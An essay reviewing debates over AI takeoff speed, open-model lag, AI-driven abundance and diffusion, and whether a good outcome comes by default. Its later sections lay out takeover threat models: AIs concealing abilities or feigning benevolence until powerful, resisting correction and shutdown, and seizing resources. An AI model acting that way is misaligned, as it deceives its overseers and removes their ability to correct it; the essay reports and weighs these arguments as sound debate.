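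Yudkowsky's evidence for a high k included human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns to better brains had not collapsed by the human level. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is more relevant to speed than to concentration. He recognised that a whole population of AIs could also pass the critical point together.

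### Christiano's continuous explosion

Emulation has progressed much more slowly than machine learning, so Hanson's scenario has lost some of its relevance. Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual progress with a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, a subject he and Yudkowsky debated at length in late 2021. Scott Alexander summarised their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

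Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be much faster than anything the world economy has experienced. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

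Christiano expects AI to improve continuously because almost every useful invention has a slightly worse predecessor that is also useful. Ships, computers and chess programs mostly improved along steady curves. When a lot of money is at stake, companies search for every available gain, so few large ones are left to find by chance.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and that AI will already have made research faster. He accepts that self-improvement leads to runaway growth, but he expects it to start weakly and pass through stages that people can observe. One project would also find it harder to get far ahead, because its rivals would have AI that was only slightly worse.

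Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean five days before instead of five years. He also argued that a smooth measure can hide an abrupt change in what AI does to the world. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, although researchers can only measure it vaguely and indirectly. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about progress on some benchmark. In the year it rises from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The IQ triples in both years, and it takes less than two and a half years to get from 5 to 66.

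The test scores of language models pose a similar problem. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. On one widely used test, OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend. But a commenter known as Gwern pointed out that the scores didn't show at what point a model would become useful. A forecaster could have predicted the scores correctly without foreseeing when that would happen.

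Christiano said that if Yudkowsky did not care about perplexity, he could choose another measure, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and Christiano would predict gradual change there too. Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give much warning. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until after AI had become dangerous, and a deceptive AI might conceal its abilities. These are good reasons not to rely on economic output for warning, but weaker reasons to think that the underlying abilities will jump.

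Yudkowsky again cited human evolution, this time as an example of an actual jump. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so small changes could bring large gains. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such gains earlier. This persuaded Alexander to give the comparison little weight. Christiano's argument also implies that abilities nobody is trying to improve could still appear suddenly.

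Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions that would separate their views, because both expected steady growth until the sudden catastrophe that only Yudkowsky predicted. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but Alexander had not worked out how the bet related to the rest of their dispute.

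### How close the followers are

By late 2026, no AI company had left the others behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models among the most capable, and other developers matched them within months. Open-weight models are the clearest evidence of how quickly capabilities spread, because anyone can download their parameters and then run and modify the models.

Several analyses have estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones. They include Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks; and results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

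| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, earlier estimate | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
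| Benchmarks with public data | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private data | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests. Across those 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and was wider in 2026. However, Semafor reported in August 2026 that the leading open models were catching up in cyber capabilities.

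A short lag can still leave a noticeable difference in ability. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). But it scored 51 on a benchmark index where the best closed model scored 60.

That difference may not protect the leader's business. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two newer open models could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. In agentic tasks, a model takes many steps by itself.

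### Which predictions have held up

Most of this favours Hanson. Useful methods have spread quickly, and AI companies have found the revenue from selling their models as hard to resist as he expected. He was also largely right about content. Current models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, whereas Yudkowsky thought a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, would be enough. Yudkowsky had also dismissed the neural networks of the time as a way to avoid understanding intelligence, but neural networks turned out to be the approach that worked.

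But Hanson expected emulations to come first, and they did not. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would develop as a collection of narrow specialists that could match a person only by working together. He argued that an AI able to replace a human researcher could learn many other jobs too, which describes today's general-purpose models much better. He was also partly right about trade, since companies mostly train their own models instead of exchanging pieces of learned knowledge. But they can still copy one another's methods, which has been enough to keep them close in capability.

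Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it, and this has held up. AI helped programmers write code for years before it began to do a substantial share of Anthropic's research with little supervision. He also expected fewer sudden jumps once people invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Investment has reached that level, and broad capability has mostly advanced in steps that rivals could match. His forecast that world output would double over four years before it doubled over one remains untested, because neither has happened yet.

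In 2008, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which researchers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it contributes little to its own improvement. He thought a self-improving AI was more likely, and said this scenario would count against him to some degree. What happened was close to this scenario. But he also predicted that researchers could not keep pushing such an AI smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. AI is only now starting to do enough research to test that prediction.

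### What automated research could change

The public record covers only models that companies have released. Anthropic, for example, has had stronger models that it did not release, so the leaders may be further ahead than the published lags show. If AI research became valuable enough, a company might use more of its chips for research and fewer for customers, as Shulman expected. Rivals would then learn less from its products.

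Even if the lag stayed the same in months, the gap in ability could become much larger. At the current pace, with software quality doubling every 4.5 months, a leader four months ahead has software a little less than twice as good as its rival's. In Chan and colleagues' example, where r is about 1.39, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If a rival follows the same path four months later, the leader's software is about 23 times as good as the rival's by the time the leader completes its ninth doubling. If r is 0.8, progress slows instead, and the same four-month lead leaves the leader's software only about 1.2 times as good.

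A strong research loop could therefore produce Yudkowsky's single winner from today's close race, without a sudden jump or secret insight. The rival would still reach the leader's current level four months later unless the leader used that time to stop it. Stopping the rival would depend on what the leader could do outside the computer in those four months, such as build factories, obtain weapons or take control of other people's machines.

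## How better AI would turn into abundance, and how fast

The gradual-abundance view relies on several steps to get from one company's better AI software to cured patients and new houses. AI must become cheap enough to use everywhere, speed up science and take over more of the work. Goods and services must then cost less to produce, and competition must lower prices until almost everyone can afford them. Any of these steps could fail even if the others succeeded. AI might become nearly free without changing much in hospitals or on building sites, or it might make a country much richer while most of the money went to a few owners.

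### From cheap computing to cheap goods

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil argues that one industry after another is turning into an information technology, and that their costs will start to fall as the cost of computing has. Medicine becomes an information technology when researchers can test drugs in simulation, manufacturing when printers make objects from digital designs, and farming when computers run indoor farms. He expects that in the 2030s people will be able to live cheaply at a standard that counts as luxurious today.

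Ray Kurzweil used speech recognition as one of his examples in an exchange with Max More. In 1985, a program that recognized 1,000 words cost $5,000 and needed three hours of training. By 2002, one that recognized 100,000 words cost $50 and needed five minutes. But software is the easiest case, because a company can copy it for almost nothing. A house also needs land, materials and builders, and better computing lowers only part of the cost until robots can do the building.

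Kurzweil's boldest promises concern health. According to Becker's chapter on him, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he told an audience in 2024 that by 2029 medical progress would give a diligent person back a year of life expectancy for every year that passed. In 2009 he had predicted that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40, which does not seem to have happened. He was more accurate about chess, predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000. One did in 1997. Programmers can test a chess program within hours, but doctors may need decades to find out whether a treatment slows ageing.

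The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, pays more attention to prices. In *Abundance* (2012), he and the journalist Steven Kotler argue that technology turns scarce things into plentiful ones. For example, aluminium is common in the Earth's crust, but it was a precious metal until chemists learned to extract it cheaply with electricity. In *Bold* (2015), they describe what happens to a product once it becomes digital. Its growth looks negligible at first, but the product later disrupts the old industry. Its price falls towards zero, a phone replaces the separate device, and nearly everyone ends up with the product.

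*Abundance* values the functions of a smartphone at about $900,000, by adding up what the separate devices cost when they first went on sale. The sum shows how far prices can fall, but it is a poor measure of how rich phone owners are, because they can't spend that value on other needs such as rent. Phones are better evidence that a technology can reach poor people, since they spread through sub-Saharan Africa by ordinary trade, without help from charities.

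### Altman's smooth curve

The best-known recent statement of the gradual-abundance view is *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and that people would experience it "bit by bit", as part of one smooth curve. He argued that intelligence and energy have long been the two main limits on progress. He expected both to become abundant in the 2030s, and wrote that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else.

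Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity computers use. He said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries. To get anywhere near that price, companies would have to make data centres and chips far more cheaply. Altman hopes robots will build more robots and chip factories, which is the slowest of the loops Forethought describes.

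Altman's forecast is also of gradual change, but it depends more than Kurzweil's on people directing how AI develops. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI reliably acts on what people want in the long term. He then wants them to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, but thinks the world will get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before.

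### Amodei's returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay that shares its title with Becker's chapter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks what would limit a superhuman workforce. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

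Amodei borrows his method from economics. An air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence can be useless when something else is in short supply. Cells grow at their own speed, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have produced results. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict even with great intelligence. Laws and habits also slow progress, and physics sets an absolute limit. Amodei thinks these limits would constantly hold AI back at first, but that it would then find ways around many of them, such as laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

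Biology is Amodei's main example. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. Scientists could have made many of these discoveries earlier. They had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or expensive experiments. He concludes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

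The CRISPR example supports the idea that insight was the bottleneck in making discoveries. It is weaker evidence about cures, because treatments still have to go through trials. Amodei is less confident about the later steps from discovery to abundance. He is optimistic about getting new medicine to poor countries, and guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest within 5 to 10 years. He is less sure that AI can make those countries rich, since better advice may not fix corruption and weak institutions.

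Amodei's "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with a GDP of about $2,000 per person, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years, but adds that the scenario is "not what happens by default". Growth of 20% a year multiplies an economy by 2.5 in five years and by 6.2 in ten, so the region would need the whole decade to reach about $12,400 per person, and longer if its population kept growing. The fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10% a year in the late twentieth century.

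Amodei also says his company talks more about risks than benefits because market forces will probably deliver AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks. He therefore agrees with Kurzweil about much of the technology, but shares the rupture view that people need to act.

The second half of that position became much more prominent in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei compared humanity to a civilization that must get through its adolescence without destroying itself. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believed in January 2026 that his country of geniuses might be a year or two away. He wrote that if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, AI will surpass people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He warned of biological weapons and massive job losses. His hopes and fears rest on the same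 capabilities, since an AI that can design a vaccine unaided has much of the knowledge needed to design a pathogen.

Amodei sees no reason why the good uses should automatically come first. He had already written in the 2024 essay that AI would probably improve health on its own but had no built-in tendency to favour democracy or peace.

### Why adoption takes so long

In 2002, More gave Kurzweil a reason to expect delay. Businesses had used computers for decades, he pointed out, but the effect on productivity became visible only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had also taken decades to have widespread effects. In his work advising companies on change, More had often seen them buy powerful customer-management software and fail to benefit because they kept their old procedures and staff incentives. Kurzweil's curves might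 therefore describe the invention of new technology much better than its effects.

More guessed that the delay could last anywhere from a couple of years to 20. He thought the last stage before the Singularity might go faster than Kurzweil's equations implied, as practice caught up with technology.

Kurzweil replied that adoption was accelerating along with everything else, and cited a chart of how long various inventions had taken to reach a quarter of the US population. This answers part of the objection, since new products do reach buyers faster than they used to, as More mostly accepted. But a household can start using a phone the day it buys one, whereas a company that buys software may have to change who does what, who approves the work and how it pays people. Kurzweil's chart doesn't measure those changes.

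Factories had the same trouble with electricity. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose sharply once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. The change took decades, partly because many factories were too valuable to rebuild.

### AI as a "normal" technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this kind of history to predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but did so through people and institutions. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

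They separate the invention of an AI method from the products that use it, and the products from their spread, or diffusion, through the economy. Narayanan divided diffusion into two further stages in his slides for a World Bank conference:

| Stage | What changes | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | AI methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Products and applications | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users |
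| Early adoption | What individual users do | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, business models and laws | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics |

Each stage has its own speed limit, and progress at one doesn't remove the limit at the next. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Better AI would not make it easier for the organisations involved to agree on a replacement. AI could also speed up lawyers' work without settling disputes any sooner, because both sides may use it to write more arguments.

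Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan is "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but access has no effect until people use it for something that matters. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. GPT-5 then began to choose the right kind of model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor take the long delay as support for their view, but the episode also shows that a better product can quickly remove obstacles that lie in the product itself.

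People who expect rapid diffusion hope that AI will do this on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their case that advanced AI might learn on the job, fit into a company's existing procedures and solve the problems that delay its own use. Firms had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor, but an AI worker might read the manuals and start. This could work well inside a single company, but it would help much less where regulators, courts or rival organisations have to agree.

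Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave little space to AI improving itself, because they think the obstacles outside an AI system will remain however much its design improves. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. An AI company can use a new model for its own research without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. Slow diffusion could therefore delay abundance for decades without delaying dangerous capabilities by nearly as much.

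### The missing quadrant

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on how much AI could change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They plan to test regularly whether AI can carry out open-ended research. In the first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents had written.

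Kapoor and colleagues sort views of AI by whether people take seriously its potential and the obstacles to its use. In their view, many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics also take only the potential seriously, and see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. This puts Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the same group, since both expect AI's capability to determine what happens to society. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers.

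Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously, and they use medicine to explain why. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that drug trials take years. The researchers agree with the sceptic about the trials but want to know how to make them faster, for instance with computer simulations or different rules.

Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and eight to test it. An AI that found the drug overnight would cut the total from 12 years to 8. Halving the testing time as well would cut it to 4, but that would require regulators, doctors and patients to cooperate.

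Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example of an executive ignoring obstacles. This is a little unfair, because his essay spends pages on the speed of experiments and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei disagrees with them about how long the obstacles will last. He points out that a malaria vaccine given once would be much easier to distribute than treatment for every infection, so a scientific advance can sometimes make an organisational problem smaller. The example is good, but it doesn't apply to problems that consist mainly of disagreement, such as air traffic control.

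### The chain in late 2026

The first link, cheaper intelligence, is the strongest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question. Computing power, the basis of Kurzweil's forecasts, has become cheaper far more slowly.

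The price of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. The decline is 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, perhaps because companies can charge extra for a new capability only until competitors match it. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. A commenter on their article added that useful work also involves failed attempts, checking and human sign-off, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut.

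Use has spread much less evenly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

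Even frequent use may not save much time overall. In an earlier estimate, Narayanan put AI's share of US working hours at between 0.5% and 3.5%, although about 40% of adults used it. He calculated that this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming AI makes people 25% more productive while they are using it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, also found much smaller effects across the economy than in experiments. It suggested that labour markets adjust slowly and that companies must reorganise to get the full benefit.

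An abundance boom should eventually show up in output per hour, because goods become cheaper relative to wages when workers produce more in the same time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years.

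The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But much of the upward revision to that figure came from investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP immediately, even if no one later finds a profitable use for it.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that official statistics capture gains in quality, convenience and access to information poorly, so they may miss some of AI's benefits. A free and accurate answer to a medical question, for example, might be worth a great deal to a patient and add nothing to GDP. Electricity also took decades to show up in productivity figures, so at this stage a technology that will transform the economy may look the same as one that won't. The figures are still evidence against the idea that capable AI gets around the usual obstacles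 at once. They support the claim that AI is getting cheap and already does much of the work in fields such as software, but they do not yet show that it is making goods in general cheaper.

### Growth and who gets it

If productivity takes off, people who live on wages could still end up with less income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive half of it. Total income then doubles to 200, but automation cuts the workers' share to a fifth, so their income falls from 50 to 40. Workers as a group would need to keep at least a quarter of the total to avoid a loss, and some would lose their jobs even then.

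Nothing so drastic has happened, but labour's share of income is falling. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. AI isn't necessarily the cause, since profits, rents and interest can also grow for other reasons. Workers as a group still gain when their share falls only slightly and the economy grows at a normal rate.

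Falling prices could make up for some lost wages, as Kurzweil and Diamandis expect. A family can live as well as before on half the income if everything it buys costs half as much. But prices will probably fall unevenly. AI may make legal advice or entertainment almost free long before it lowers the price of land in a crowded city. A family with no income would also still need help to buy food, even if food were cheap.

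Amodei distinguishes unequal access to new technology from unequal wealth. He is fairly optimistic about access in rich countries, where competition lowers prices and voters can demand that governments provide important treatments to everyone. He considers unequal wealth the harder problem. As long as AI does only 90% of a job, he argues, the person who does the other 10% becomes more productive and may earn more. Even if AI surpassed people at everything, they might keep some work if AI remained expensive for certain tasks. In the long run, he expects AI to become so good and so cheap that neither argument holds, and the present economic system would then stop making sense. He suggests a universal basic income as a small part of the answer and admits that nobody has worked out the rest.

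By 2026, Amodei was warning of a concentration of wealth that would "break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). He feared "personal fortunes well into the trillions", with political influence to match (Fortune, 2026). He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would move a great deal of money, but the donors would decide where it goes, and the pledge doesn't bind the owners of other AI companies.

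Altman ended his 2025 essay by predicting intelligence "too cheap to meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that in March 2026 he described a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like water or electricity. The price might be low enough for almost everyone to afford, but the profits would still go to the company selling it, unless competitors forced the price down to cost or governments taxed and redistributed them.

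## Whether a good outcome comes by default

Every step from better AI to abundance assumes that AI systems will keep serving people as they become more capable. Optimists give four main reasons to expect this without special effort: people will merge with their machines, AI will carry human values because it comes from human intelligence, buyers will reject AI that harms them, and gradual change will leave time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and others who hold the rupture view doubt that these protections would hold once AI became much more capable than its makers. A third possibility is that people lose control slowly, without a takeover, while AI does roughly what its customers ask.

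### Merger and inheritance

Kurzweil answers the fear of hostile machines by predicting that people will become part of them. The publisher's summary of his *The Singularity is Nearer* dates superintelligent AI to the 2030s. By 2045, according to the summary, people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. On this view, there will be no separate AI to fear as long as people keep their own goals.

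The order of events is a problem for the merger argument. On these dates, people might live beside superintelligent AI for years before they could merge with it, and merger might not protect them for long afterwards. In More and Kurzweil's 2002 exchange, Kurzweil expected the period of growing intimacy between people and machines to be "relatively brief", after which artificial intelligence would vastly exceed that of unenhanced humans. If the artificial part does nearly all of a merged person's thinking, the outcome depends on that part's goals, so the argument works only if AI inherits human values.

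Kurzweil expected artificial intelligence to inherit human morals because engineers would model it on the brain. He predicted that by 2029 they would work out how each region functions and recreate its abilities in machines. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), the AI and nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall agreed that machines patterned on human brains would have human morals built in. But he thought it "all too likely" that engineers would find a shortcut without that safeguard. He argued that corporations already relied on software that no manager understood, and that it was a short step to software that made more profitable decisions than the managers did.

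Hall was right about the shortcut, since developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing long before anyone could copy a brain. Because people wrote that text, the models still learn a great deal about what people value. But they also learn from human lies, crimes and stories about murderous robots, and a system that has learned what people value won't necessarily act on it.

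### Buyers and time

The argument from markets is that companies would have to make AI serve their customers, even if the AI lacked good values. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply mostly out of self-interest, because customers want it and can pay for it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so what people want guides much of what the economy produces. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI cheated its customers should lose them to a rival.

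Market competition protects buyers from harm they notice and can avoid by going elsewhere, but it does much less for everyone else. An AI that helps its owner defraud strangers might sell very well, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that markets have supported many repugnant trades, including human trafficking. Buyers also can't reject an AI for a fault that appears only after the AI has become too powerful to withdraw.

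Kurzweil relies more on institutions and time. In a 2014 essay, *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, he replied to warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk by arguing that one or two billion people already had AI, so future conflicts would be between groups that all had AI to help them. He expected human-level AI in 2029, which he thought left time to devise ethical standards. His model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. By his account, there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. He thought the most important way to keep AI safe was to improve human governance and social institutions.

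He told Fortune (2017) that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were all potential existential risks, but that technology had historically helped people more than it had hurt them. This record is good evidence about ordinary accidents but weak evidence about a disaster that nobody survives, because any civilization able to look back on its history must have avoided one so far.

Asilomar is also an awkward example of a good outcome by default, because scientists stopped to consider the dangers and agreed on rules before anything had gone badly wrong. This is close to what proponents of the rupture view call for. The biologists could also correct their rules without the organisms resisting.

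Chan and colleagues argue that correction might fail even in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computer security, where attack and defence are both digital. Chan and colleagues also think AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes generally superhuman, which would give people more time.

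### Why a capable AI might not care about people

Yudkowsky and colleagues set out the Singularity Institute's case in 2010. They described the danger as an AI's indifference to people, and dismissed the idea of machines that resent their masters and rebel. An AI might have other uses for the energy, land and materials that people need to live. A superintelligence with access to networks and robots could take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would probably not survive.

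The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. A system that is good at achieving its goals won't necessarily have kind ones. The standard example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It may understand that people would rather live than become paperclips, but their preference doesn't change the number of paperclips, so it doesn't affect the AI's choices.

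The next claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give an AI many of the same intermediate aims. Having energy and materials and staying switched on would help an AI make paperclips, cure diseases or prove theorems. An AI also has reason to protect its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee the killings. They intend this as a hopeful point, since an AI that began with good goals would try to keep them. But an AI that valued only paperclips would also resist correction, because it could foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

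An AI that is still weak gains nothing by resisting openly, because its makers would switch it off. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore expect that some unsafe AIs would pretend to be benevolent until they were powerful enough to stop pretending. These AIs would appear helpful in earlier tests.

The last claim is that people may not get a second try. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought designers should assume that they cannot forcibly restrain an AI far beyond human level. He also ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. A reader of the economist Bryan Caplan's blog explained the problem using ordinary programming. When he repaired software that had corrupted files, hard drives and firmware, he always began by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, but there is no backup of the world.

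In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky, Caplan identified a gap in the argument. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted the reasoning about resources and concealment, but he pointed out that no person or species is automatically nice either. To justify alarm, Yudkowsky needed the further premise that AIs have a substantial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible only because he thought governments would build such AIs on purpose. He also sided with Hanson in rejecting a rapid jump in capability.

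Caplan was right that something is missing. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. It leaves open which minds developers will produce, and that depends on how they train AI. If training reliably produces good values, it doesn't matter that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

Another reader gave each of Yudkowsky's four steps even odds at best, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded there was probably nothing to worry about. The multiplication is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps are true. Even then, a 6% chance of disaster would be worth worrying about, just as it would be for someone boarding an aeroplane.

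### What each side has to deny

Each of the four optimistic reasons denies a particular premise of the rupture argument:

| Reason for optimism | Premise it denies | How the reason could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People merge with AI | Superintelligence will be a separate agent with goals of its own | AI becomes superintelligent first, or the artificial part comes to dominate |
| AI inherits human values | Training could leave an AI with almost any goal | AI learns what people value without adopting it, or copies their worst conduct |
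| Buyers reject harmful AI | A dangerous AI can seem safe until it is powerful | The harm is hidden or delayed, or falls on people who are not customers |
| Gradual change allows correction | People may get only one try | AI slowly becomes too strong to correct before anyone notices the fault |

None of them denies that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber comes closer to denying it. Readers of Caplan's blog discussed his view that superintelligent AIs would be interested mainly in one another, as people are mainly interested in people, and would leave humans alone as people leave ants alone. In his view, space would also suit their projects better than Earth. One reader answered that people tolerate ants because ants do useful ecological work and can't threaten them, whereas a superintelligence might not need humans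 for anything, and humans might still be able to switch it off or build a rival.

Gradual progress helps less than it appears to, because developers can practise only on systems they can still shut down. Suppose AI improves smoothly for seven years before it becomes strong enough to resist any attempt to shut it down. Seven years of practice on weaker systems is enough if their faults resemble those of stronger ones, but not if some faults appear only when a system could act on them without being stopped.

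### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2010, the Singularity Institute said its job was not to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of its successor MIRI, were far more certain in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book as arguing that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than people at everything. The claim applies to superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and the book calls for a halt to its development.

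The book tries to supply the premise that Caplan found missing. Developers do not write an AI's goals into its code. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes but produced people who like sweet food and then invented sweeteners with no nutritional value. A superintelligence might likewise pursue goals that resembled its training targets only while it was weak. Few of the worlds that best satisfied such strange goals would have people in them.

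Reviewers criticized the book's evidence and confidence more than its logic. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that a book with this title should be full of evidence for the title's claim, and that this one is not. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint deserves a reply. Nobody can have direct evidence about a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but researchers can test the book's claims about training on existing models.

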